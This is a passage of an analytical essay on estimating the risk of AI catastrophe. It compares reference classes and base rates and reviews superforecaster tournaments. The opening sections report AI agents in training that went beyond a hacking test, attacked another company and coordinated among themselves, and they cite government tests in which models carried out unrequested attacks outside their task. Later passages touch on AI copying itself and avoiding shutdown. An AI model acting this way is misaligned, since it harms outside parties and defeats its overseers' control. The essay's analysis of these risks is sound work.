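By the definition used here, a tool acts only as its user directs. OpenAI had directed its agents to hack, but only within a test, and nobody told them to attack another company or to coordinate on a shared board. They chose those steps themselves, so they were not acting as tools. The Los Angeles Times commentary that blamed the handlers may still be right about responsibility, just as a dog's owner is to blame for leaving the gate open if the dog bites the postman, even though she never told it to bite.

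The incident also counts against Hanson's confidence in monitoring. OpenAI had strong reason to watch agents it was training to hack, but the company took a week after the attack to identify them as its own, and another company suffered the damage. His case for extending liability to protect outsiders looks stronger as a result.

METR thought the agents had attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored. That is a narrow aim, and nothing in the incident is evidence that they wanted lasting power. People stopped them, and OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. A sceptic can fairly say that societies learn from accidents like this one, which was visible and which everyone survived. Such incidents are likely whether or not people will learn to control AI agents, so they are weak evidence either way.

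It would be more informative to know how often newer models go beyond their task. The UK's AI Security Institute gave models a simulated network and counted how often they completed an unrequested attack on targets outside their task. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and an early version of the newer GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%, with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off. Part of the increase may reflect greater skill, since a weaker model might attempt the same attack and fail. But a model that attempts such attacks as often as before and succeeds more often is also harder to control.

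## Which reference class fits AI?

Sceptics usually class AI as one more invention, while many of their critics see it as a rival to humanity. Inventions and rivals have very different track records, so people who agree on all the history can still have very different priors about AI catastrophe.

The nineteenth-century logician John Venn made up a patient to illustrate the difficulty of choosing a reference class. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. John Smith is English and has tuberculosis. A doctor would advise him against moving to Madeira based on his nationality, but recommend it based on his illness.

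Any case belongs to many classes, and an outcome may be common in one and rare in another. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Many treated it as a flaw in the theory that probabilities are frequencies, but in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) argues that it affects every theory of probability that gives people useful guidance. He thinks part of the puzzle disappears once people accept that a probability always depends on a condition. For example, a patient named Smith has one chance of benefiting from a treatment given that he is English and another given that he is ill, and neither is more truly his chance. But Hájek concedes that this doesn't tell Smith's doctor which one to use.

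The doctor can judge Smith's prospects in Madeira from other English people with tuberculosis only if enough of them have moved there. Every detail the doctor adds makes the past cases more like Smith's but leaves fewer of them. For AI, narrowing the class this way eventually leaves no cases, because no machine more capable than people exists.

*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical methods can reduce the problem for anyone who makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for a single case. An insurer can compare thousands of forecasts with what happened and drop the reference classes that led to bad forecasts, but nobody can do that for the arrival of superhuman AI.

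### Alexander's two base rates

In his reply to Cowen in Astral Codex Ten, Alexander showed how much the base rate for AI catastrophe depends on the reference class. People have made about a hundred major inventions since the start of agriculture, and none killed humanity, which suggests a rate of about 0%. But he also counted about a dozen occasions in human ancestry when a more intelligent species followed a less intelligent one, as *Homo erectus* followed *Homo habilis*. He wrote that the newcomers wiped out their predecessors each time, which suggests a rate of about 100%.

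Members of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, call this kind of exchange "reference class tennis" and say that it can't be won and is best avoided. Alexander concludes that choosing between base rates takes as much argument as any other approach to the question, and that Cowen had not supplied that argument.

Neither of his rates is reliable. A hundred is a round number, and a list that long would have to include things like spectacles, which could never have threatened humanity. Such cases lengthen the record without making it more informative. If only twenty of the hundred inventions could have done very wide harm, Laplace's rule gives a 4.5% chance of catastrophe from the next one, compared with 1.0% for the full hundred.

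The claim about successor species fits the fossil record poorly. *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* seem to have lived in the same part of Kenya for nearly half a million years. *Homo erectus* also shared the area with *Paranthropus boisei*, a heavy-jawed relative with a smaller brain. In 2024 researchers described footprints that the two had probably left on the same lakeshore within days of each other, about 1.5 million years ago. In Java, *Homo erectus* survived until roughly 110,000 years ago and probably died out before our own species reached the island. Sometimes an older species may have evolved into a newer one rather than being wiped out by it.

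Alexander's case is stronger for our own species. About 100,000 years ago, *Homo sapiens* shared the world with Neanderthals, Denisovans and at least two small-bodied island species in South-East Asia. All are now extinct. The Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago, after overlapping with our species in Europe for several thousand years. Researchers still disagree about how much competition, a changing climate and small populations each contributed. The two groups also interbred, and most people outside Africa inherit 1–2% of their DNA from Neanderthals.

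That leaves about four groups that disappeared for uncertain reasons, instead of a dozen that were exterminated. The record is still worrying, because none of the four kept any control over its future, whether *Homo sapiens* killed, outcompeted or absorbed its members.

### Six candidates

Participants in the debate have compared AI to several other things. The percentages for inventions and general-purpose technologies below come from Laplace's rule.

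| Class | Rate it suggests | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|
| Major inventions | 0 of about 100 caused extinction, or 1.0% for the next | Most could never have threatened humanity |
| General-purpose technologies | 0 of 24, or 3.8% for the next | None pursued goals of its own |
| Successor species | Close to 100% for the four human species that *Homo sapiens* outlived | Few cases, with disputed causes |
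| Conquest by better-equipped societies | High for losing independence, low for dying out | Disease did much of the killing |
| Prophecies of collapse | Close to 0% for prophecies of extinction | Only the collider alarm has had a proper test |
| Transitions between growth rates | 0% for extinction, but a huge jump in speed each time | Very few cases and rough data |

The conquests show why the outcome must be defined as carefully as the reference class. The economic historian Philip Hoffman estimates that Europeans controlled 84% of the globe by 1914, so most of the societies they invaded lost their independence. Few peoples died out completely, though, and most colonies later regained independence. A sceptic could infer that loss of control need not be permanent. But colonised people had the same abilities as their rulers and could learn to use their weapons and laws, whereas people might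 never catch up with a superhuman AI.

The causes of past conquests don't fully apply to AI either. Hernán Cortés took the Aztec capital in 1521 with tens of thousands of Indigenous allies, after smallpox had killed many of its defenders. An AI might recruit human allies, but it would not spread disease simply by coming into contact with people. Looking only at famous conquests also leaves out encounters that ended without one. In the early fifteenth century, Chinese fleets much larger than the local navies visited India, Arabia and East Africa but founded no colonies there.

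### Hanson's growth transitions

Hanson doubts that a single AI will suddenly take over the world, yet the reference class he prefers gives reason to expect sudden change. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) fits curves to estimates of world output over the past two million years. In his preferred version, long periods of steady growth, which he calls growth modes, each gave way to a much faster mode. Output doubled about every 224,000 years among hunters and every 909 years among farmers. He puts the underlying doubling time under industry at 6.3 years. The world economy was doubling only about every 15 years when he wrote, which he attributed to a still incomplete change from farming.

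Farming economies therefore grew about 246 times as fast as hunting ones, and industrial economies about 144 times as fast as farming ones. Dividing 6.3 years by those two numbers gives a next doubling time of between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. Hanson is a little more cautious in *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on his blog. He expects the switch to come sometime in the next century or so and to take no more than five years. Afterwards, he expects the economy to double every month or faster. An economy that doubled every month would be about 4,000 times as large after a year.

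Factory owners needed about four decades to electrify, and Congress took even longer to set national safety standards for cars. A five-year transition would leave little time for that kind of adjustment. An economist who cites Hanson's transitions as reassurance can't consistently assume that AI will spread as slowly as electricity did.

A fast transition isn't necessarily dangerous, and humanity survived the earlier ones. But people who kept to the old way of life often fared badly. DNA from ancient skeletons indicates that farmers who spread from what is now Turkey largely replaced the hunter-gatherers in much of Europe.

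Hanson's forecast is fragile. He also fitted a simpler curve with an extra mode between farming and industry, and it matched the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%. It puts the next mode's doubling time anywhere from 18 days to four years. His preferred curve gave 1976 and 1996 as estimated start dates for the next mode, and both had passed when he revised the paper in 2000. In the abstract of a later version, he says the record "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days, but by 2023 he was writing of months.

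*A note on historical economic growth*, from Karnofsky's blog, points out that growth could have accelerated continuously rather than in separate modes. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* draws a more modest conclusion that holds in either case. Growth has risen greatly over history, so even someone who distrusts every explanation of the rise should give some probability to another such rise.

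### Freitas-Groff's survey of six classes

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), the economist Zachary Freitas-Groff collected rates from six reference classes instead of defending one. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do most of what people can do, and he focused on AGI that surpasses them. For some classes he estimated how often a newcomer caused extinction or a proxy for it, such as a dangerous product fault. For others he estimated the share of available resources the newcomer took. The table gives his averages for the first fifty years after superhuman AGI arrives.

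| Class | Extinction, arithmetic mean | Extinction, geometric mean | Share of resources, arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| More capable species | 6.7% | 0.5% | 6.0% |
| Known extinction risks, such as asteroids | 0.005% | 0.0004% | – |
| Governments and companies | – | – | 20% |
| Earlier inventions | 3.9% | 2.8% | 13.7% |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% | 0.14% | 30.5% |
| Product defects | 2.3% | 0.06% | – |

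The reference class problem reappears inside these classes. For species, one estimate Freitas-Groff uses is that half of all very large animals, such as mammoths, died out soon after humans arrived. But humans are one of eight species of great ape, and he knows of no extinctions caused by the other seven. Averaged over all eight, the rate is 6.25%, and averaged over about 450 species of primate, it is 0.1%. The dispute is over whether AI would affect people as humans affected mammoths or as gorillas affected their neighbours. He gives weight to every version, but accepts that humans may be the better guide because they are the most intelligent of the apes.

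He also found a pattern in human history that is relevant to Hanson's transitions. Humans seem to have wiped out 62–80% of the large animals in the Americas and Australia, where they arrived suddenly, but only 11–26% in Africa and Eurasia. The climate was also changing in many of these places, so humans may not have caused all the extinctions. If sudden arrival explains the difference, an abrupt transition to AI would be more dangerous than a gradual one.

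For inventions, he went through Wikipedia's timeline and picked out the ones he thought an observer might reasonably have feared. He then used a variant of Laplace's rule that adds half a catastrophe and half a harmless case to the record. This gives a 6.3% chance of catastrophe if about seven past inventions looked threatening and 0.6% if about eighty did, so the result depends heavily on his judgement of which ones would have looked threatening. He suggests treating these figures as an upper limit, because they ignore everything else people know about humanity's survival.

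His estimates from AI accidents are the weakest. He extrapolated from at most a few dozen deadly incidents to the death of eight billion people, and none of the curves he tried passed a goodness-of-fit test.

To combine the figures, Freitas-Groff chose weights by hand. He gave less weight to figures that largely repeated one another, and among the classes he gave the most to species, followed by known extinction risks. Then he calculated two kinds of average. The arithmetic mean of 10% and 0.001% is about 5%. The geometric mean, which comes from multiplying the figures and taking the square root, is only about 0.1%, because very low figures pull it down much further. (He applied it to odds, which makes little difference for small probabilities.)

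Across all the classes, his arithmetic mean for extinction within fifty years is about 4% and his geometric mean is about 0.03%. His prior for extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one interprets and combines the classes. His prior for the share of humanity's current resources that AI would control ranges from 5% to 60%, with averages of about 16% and 26%. He expects the risk of a catastrophe that includes permanent loss of power to lie between the extinction and resource figures.

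The resource figures are easy to misread as the chance of losing control. One of them is the share of American output that the government spends, about 44%, and Americans have not lost control of their future as a result. AI could run a large share of an economy on people's instructions, and Freitas-Groff accepts that this might even improve the future. At least one figure also looks like a mistake, because his average fifty-year estimate for AI's share of the economy, 30.5%, is below his lowest estimate, 34.3%.

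Freitas-Groff calls the work rough and encourages readers to adjust his priors. It is mainly useful for showing which reference class someone needs to reach a given probability. Only the raw record of humans and large animals produces a chance of extinction well above 50%. An arithmetic mean below 0.01% requires grouping AI with asteroids and exploding stars. He thinks this grouping probably understates the danger because an AI, unlike an asteroid, could try to harm people.

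### Two objections to the exercise

Kapoor and Narayanan would not base policy on any of these numbers. In AI as Normal Technology, they describe a scale from events with good reference classes to events with hardly any. Coin tosses come first, then car accidents, then political events. No country had left the euro by 2015, for instance, but Tetlock points out that forecasters could still compare a Greek exit to failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency. Kapoor and Narayanan put extinction by AI beyond all of these. They accept that astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI.

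They accept that history can teach qualitative lessons, and they use the example of electricity to argue that AI will spread slowly. This is defensible, because people have measured the spread of many technologies through an economy but have never observed a society losing control to a machine. Their objection is strongest against anyone who presents a figure such as 4% as a measurement. Governments still have to judge the danger, because a decision about how much testing to require will reflect some view of the risk, even if nobody states it as a number.

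Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, objects to how loosely people use the term "outside view". In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), he says they now use it for extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. He found that some people called one well-known forecast of AI progress an outside view and others called it an inside view. He guesses that only about a fifth of uses involve a reference class.

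The label "outside view" matters because the evidence that outside views work comes largely from studies of reference classes with real data. That evidence doesn't support someone who merely finds extinction by AI too strange to believe. Kokotajlo would keep reference classes but drop the phrase "outside view", and he wants people to say "analogy" when the cases are few or the resemblance is loose. By that standard, most of the six candidates in the earlier table are analogies. He also rejects the argument that people must rely on the outside view because nobody has seen an AGI takeoff, meaning a rapid rise in AI's abilities. He replies that the method works badly because there are no past cases. The lack of cases also makes detailed predictions hard to check, so his point is a reason to be less confident in both approaches.

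Kokotajlo is also wary of a common compromise, which is to weight several methods by intuition and add up the results. Freitas-Groff chooses his weights partly by intuition, but he publishes them so that others can change them.

### How much an average depends on its weights

Averaging across reference classes makes sense when it is unclear which class a case belongs to, as with an unidentified wild mushroom. Suppose the mushroom has a 2% chance of belonging to a species that kills 90% of the people who eat it, and otherwise belongs to one that kills 1%. Of 1,000 people who each eat such a mushroom, 20 get the deadlier species and 18 of them die. About 10 of the other 980 also die, so the overall risk is 2.8%. If the chance of the deadlier species is 20%, 188 people die and the risk is 18.8%.

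The same sum applies if AI might turn out either like a rival, with a 90% rate of catastrophe, or like an ordinary invention, with a 1% rate. These rates are only examples, but they show how much the weights matter. To put the overall risk of catastrophe below 2%, a sceptic would have to give the rivals a weight of less than about 1.1%, while a critic would have to give them more than 55% to put it above 50%.

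The geometric mean would give about 3.8% for the mushroom instead of 18.8%, which is wrong because 188 people in 1,000 die. If Freitas-Groff's weights are meant as the chances that AI will behave like each class, his 4% is the more meaningful of his two averages for extinction.

Averaging can still mislead when a case belongs to both classes. A doctor who gave Smith's nationality and illness equal weight would conclude that Madeira has a 50% chance of helping him. But if English people with tuberculosis are a small share of both English people and tuberculosis patients, Madeira might help nearly all of them or harm nearly all of them without changing either group's rate much. AI is certainly an invention and may also become a rival. The weight given to each class therefore has to reflect how likely AI is to behave like its members, and resemblance alone does not establish that.

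### What could justify a weight

The best reason to give a reference class a large weight is that whatever produced its rate of catastrophe is also present in AI. People have survived past inventions largely because they decided when to use them and could stop, which protects them from AI only while they can still stop it. Many large animals died out because they bred so slowly that even light hunting killed them faster than they could replace themselves. People breed slowly too, but they can recognise a threat, organise against it and decide whether to build it in the first place. Neither history fully applies to AI, so it is hard to justify giving either class all the weight or none.

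A hundred inventions give a more precise rate than four extinct human species, but that precision doesn't make them a relevant class for AI. We would learn very little about the safety of a nuclear reactor from the records of a million kettles. A small class does call for extra caution, because reinterpreting one fossil can change its rate considerably.

It also helps to choose the class before knowing its rate, as a researcher might choose a statistical test before seeing the data. That is no longer possible for the main classes, since everyone in the debate knows that no invention has caused the kind of catastrophe feared from AI and that the Neanderthals went extinct. People can still write down a rule for choosing classes and test it on earlier cases. For example, judging every new weapon by earlier weapons would have led a forecaster in 1938 to give almost no chance to a single bomb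 destroying a city, while judging every new danger by the worst disaster it resembled would have stopped the Large Hadron Collider.

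## How have forecasters who start from base rates done on AI?

Economists who doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe seldom say how unlikely they think it is, which makes their forecasts hard to score. Nobody seems to have surveyed economists as a group on this question either. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026) surveyed 69 leading economists between October 2025 and February 2026, but its questions were about AI's economic effects.

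The best substitutes are superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier contests to predict world events, usually no more than two years ahead. They typically start from a base rate and adjust it for the details of the case. The Institute has questioned them about AI repeatedly since 2022. They agree with the sceptics that extinction is very unlikely, but AI has mostly advanced faster than they expected.

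### The persuasion tournament

From June to October 2022, the Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants, roughly half superforecasters and half experts, made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They worked first alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters or experts, then in mixed teams. Finally, each mixed team read another team's arguments. The Institute paid participants for both accuracy and persuasive reasoning.

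Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the Institute, reports that the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave it 3%. For AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 2.13% and 12%. Neither question covered a permanent loss of control that left most people alive, so the figures exclude that kind of AI catastrophe.

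Because forecasts about dates as distant as 2100 could not be checked in time to reward accuracy, the Institute asked participants to predict one another's forecasts and rewarded those who came closest. People who did well at this tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk. This may reflect familiarity as much as good judgement, since superforecasters beat the experts only in predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small group who often discuss forecasts together.

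Months of debate changed few participants' minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence by Bayes' rule. They think it more likely that participants looked for support for their existing beliefs, because nobody would soon prove them wrong. As evidence, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried others were. A sceptic who expects no verdict before 2100 also has little reason to fear being proved wrong soon.

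Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* offered a more mundane explanation. Their teammates were mostly anonymous usernames, and replies could take more than a week. Other readers questioned the makeup of the expert group. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Half the experts also dropped out. The experts' 3% estimate may therefore not represent the views of experts in general, although the later survey of AI researchers found a median of 5% for a somewhat broader outcome.

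The same readers noticed that estimates of very small probabilities can depend heavily on how the question is asked. When the Institute asked members of the public for odds, such as one in a thousand, instead of a percentage, their estimates of the chance of extinction fell by a factor of about a million. An employee of the Institute expected a smaller effect on superforecasters, who are used to probabilities, but had no test to cite.

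### Sceptics and worried experts try again

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a smaller project that the Institute ran in April and May 2023 to get more time from each participant. The researchers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put extinction by AI below 1% in the tournament and argued their case well. They also recruited 11 concerned participants whom they expected to put it above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism movement recommended most of the concerned group. Because the researchers picked people for their disagreement, the results are evidence of how each side reasons but not of how common its views are.

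The sceptics and the concerned participants both estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates. Three did so because governments and the public had begun to take the danger seriously, not because of the sceptics' arguments. Another did so after learning more about how often other species died out after humans arrived.

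The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. Both groups also expected AI to become powerful. The sceptics' median probability that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 was 90%, and the concerned group's was 88%.

The two groups disagreed about what would happen later. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as the loss of half the population or a collapse in well-being, the median probability was 40% among the concerned and 30% among the sceptics. An economist who cites the sceptics' 0.12% as reassurance should also mention their 30%. Several sceptics found even their low figures worrying,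 and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

### How much could evidence by 2030 settle?

Participants and researchers proposed about 250 events that might bring the groups closer to agreement by 2030. One of the best was a finding by METR or a similar organisation that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a sceptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If METR made such a finding, the gap would widen to about 30 points, because the concerned participant would become much more worried while the sceptic's view would hardly change. If 2030 passed without one, the gap would shrink to about 19 points. Weighting each outcome by how likely the pair thought it was, the researchers expected that learning the answer would narrow the gap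 by about 1.2 points, or 5%.

Other sceptics would react more strongly to the finding, raising their median estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only a 1% chance of happening. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 did not meet this test because people were able to stop them.

### Base rates and the burden of proof

The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. They distrusted long theoretical arguments, and one cited the year 2000 bug as a warning against them, though the bug did little harm at least partly because people worked to prevent it. The concerned group started from the extinction of large mammals after humans reached their continents. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but the sceptics applied this to the claim that AI would kill a species that had survived for hundreds of thousands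 of years, and the concerned group to the claim that people would survive alongside machines more intelligent than themselves.

One concerned participant noticed that the groups also calculated the risk differently. Sceptics listed everything that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out and multiplied the probabilities, while concerned participants did the same with everything that would have to go right for humanity to survive.

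Suppose there are four independent steps, each with a 30% chance of going badly. The chance of extinction is 0.8% if all four must go badly, but 76% if a single failure is enough, so two people can agree about every step and still reach very different estimates. The history of technology does not establish which case AI resembles. Someone who starts from a low base rate will naturally ask for a full list of what must go wrong for AI to cause extinction, while someone who starts from the record of mammal extinctions will ask what is preventing each possible failure.

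### How accurate were the forecasts?

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what AI later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
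| Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The median superforecaster expected AI to win gold at the Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. Both forecasts were too late, and the superforecasters' was further off.

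Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. These rules, which assume that the future will resemble the past, did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

Both groups made the opposite error on green technology, where they expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen.

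Experts have continued to underestimate AI. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel about a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, and that GPT-5.2 solved five where earlier models had already solved three between them. The advance was smaller than the percentages suggest, but it still came almost five years ahead of the forecast.

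The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a similar case from spring 2026. The median superforecaster predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks that take people 3.5 hours, with 80% reliability. Before the survey closed, METR had already published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

The panel also ranked AI against earlier technologies. On average, superforecasters gave a 34% chance that by 2040 its impact would match that of electricity, 23% that it would match agriculture and 8.5% that it would match the rise of humans. Over the previous nine months, their estimates of AI's importance had risen about twice as much as the experts' had. Their most common ranking moved from the level of credit cards in the earlier survey to that of electricity in spring 2026. But 70% of them expected AI to have a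 positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, so they were not predicting disaster.

### Does underestimating AI mean underestimating the danger?

Someone who is wrong about how soon AI will win a mathematics medal may still be right that it will not kill everyone. The tournament offers a way to estimate how much the first error matters to the second. Afterwards, the Institute asked participants to suppose that by 2070 cheap AI could fully replace human labour, or had transformed the world as deeply. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' median chance of extinction by 2100 then rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. (The starting figures differ from the earlier ones because only some participants answered.)

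So a person who shared the superforecasters' views and became certain that such AI would arrive by 2070 should more than quadruple their estimate of the risk. They would still be less worried than the experts were without that assumption. Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether AI would develop dangerous goals, whether it could kill everyone, and how people would respond. Exam scores provide little evidence on any of these questions.

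The Institute also found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of the probability of extinction, but this is a weak test because most of the questions were not about AI. One reader of the tournament announcement noted that some forecasting groups with excellent records, including the website Metaculus, gave higher estimates of the risk from AI than the average superforecaster. He admitted that the sample was tiny and that he might have noticed the pattern because he was worried himself.

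The missed forecasts count more against the idea that AI will progress at the pace of earlier technologies. The experts gave the Olympiad result a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%, so by Bayes' rule that result alone favours the experts' view of AI progress by almost four to one. The other three results also favour the experts' view, but they add less evidence than they seem to, because better language models drove them all.

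A sceptic can reply that the superforecasters chose the wrong base rate. Extending the trend in AI's own performance is also an outside view, and it might have predicted these results better than the usual speed of technological change. This reply defends the method, but makes its forecasts less reassuring, because AI's performance has improved rapidly.

### Forecasts that ran ahead of AI

Many people have also expected AI to advance faster than it did. Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer who later won the Nobel prize in economics, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still employ radiologists, and many have too few. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be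 on the road the following year, but none were.

Predictions of harm have been premature too. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2, partly because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news. It released the full version that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

Some tournament participants cited this history to argue that advanced AI would not arrive soon. It is a reasonable basis for doubting any predicted date, including the concerned group's 2045. But these examples are famous because they were wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often such predictions fail. Simon was also wrong only about when the machines would arrive, which is not evidence that they would be harmless. The Institute set the tournament's questions before anyone knew the answers, and the AI forecasts mostly underestimated progress.
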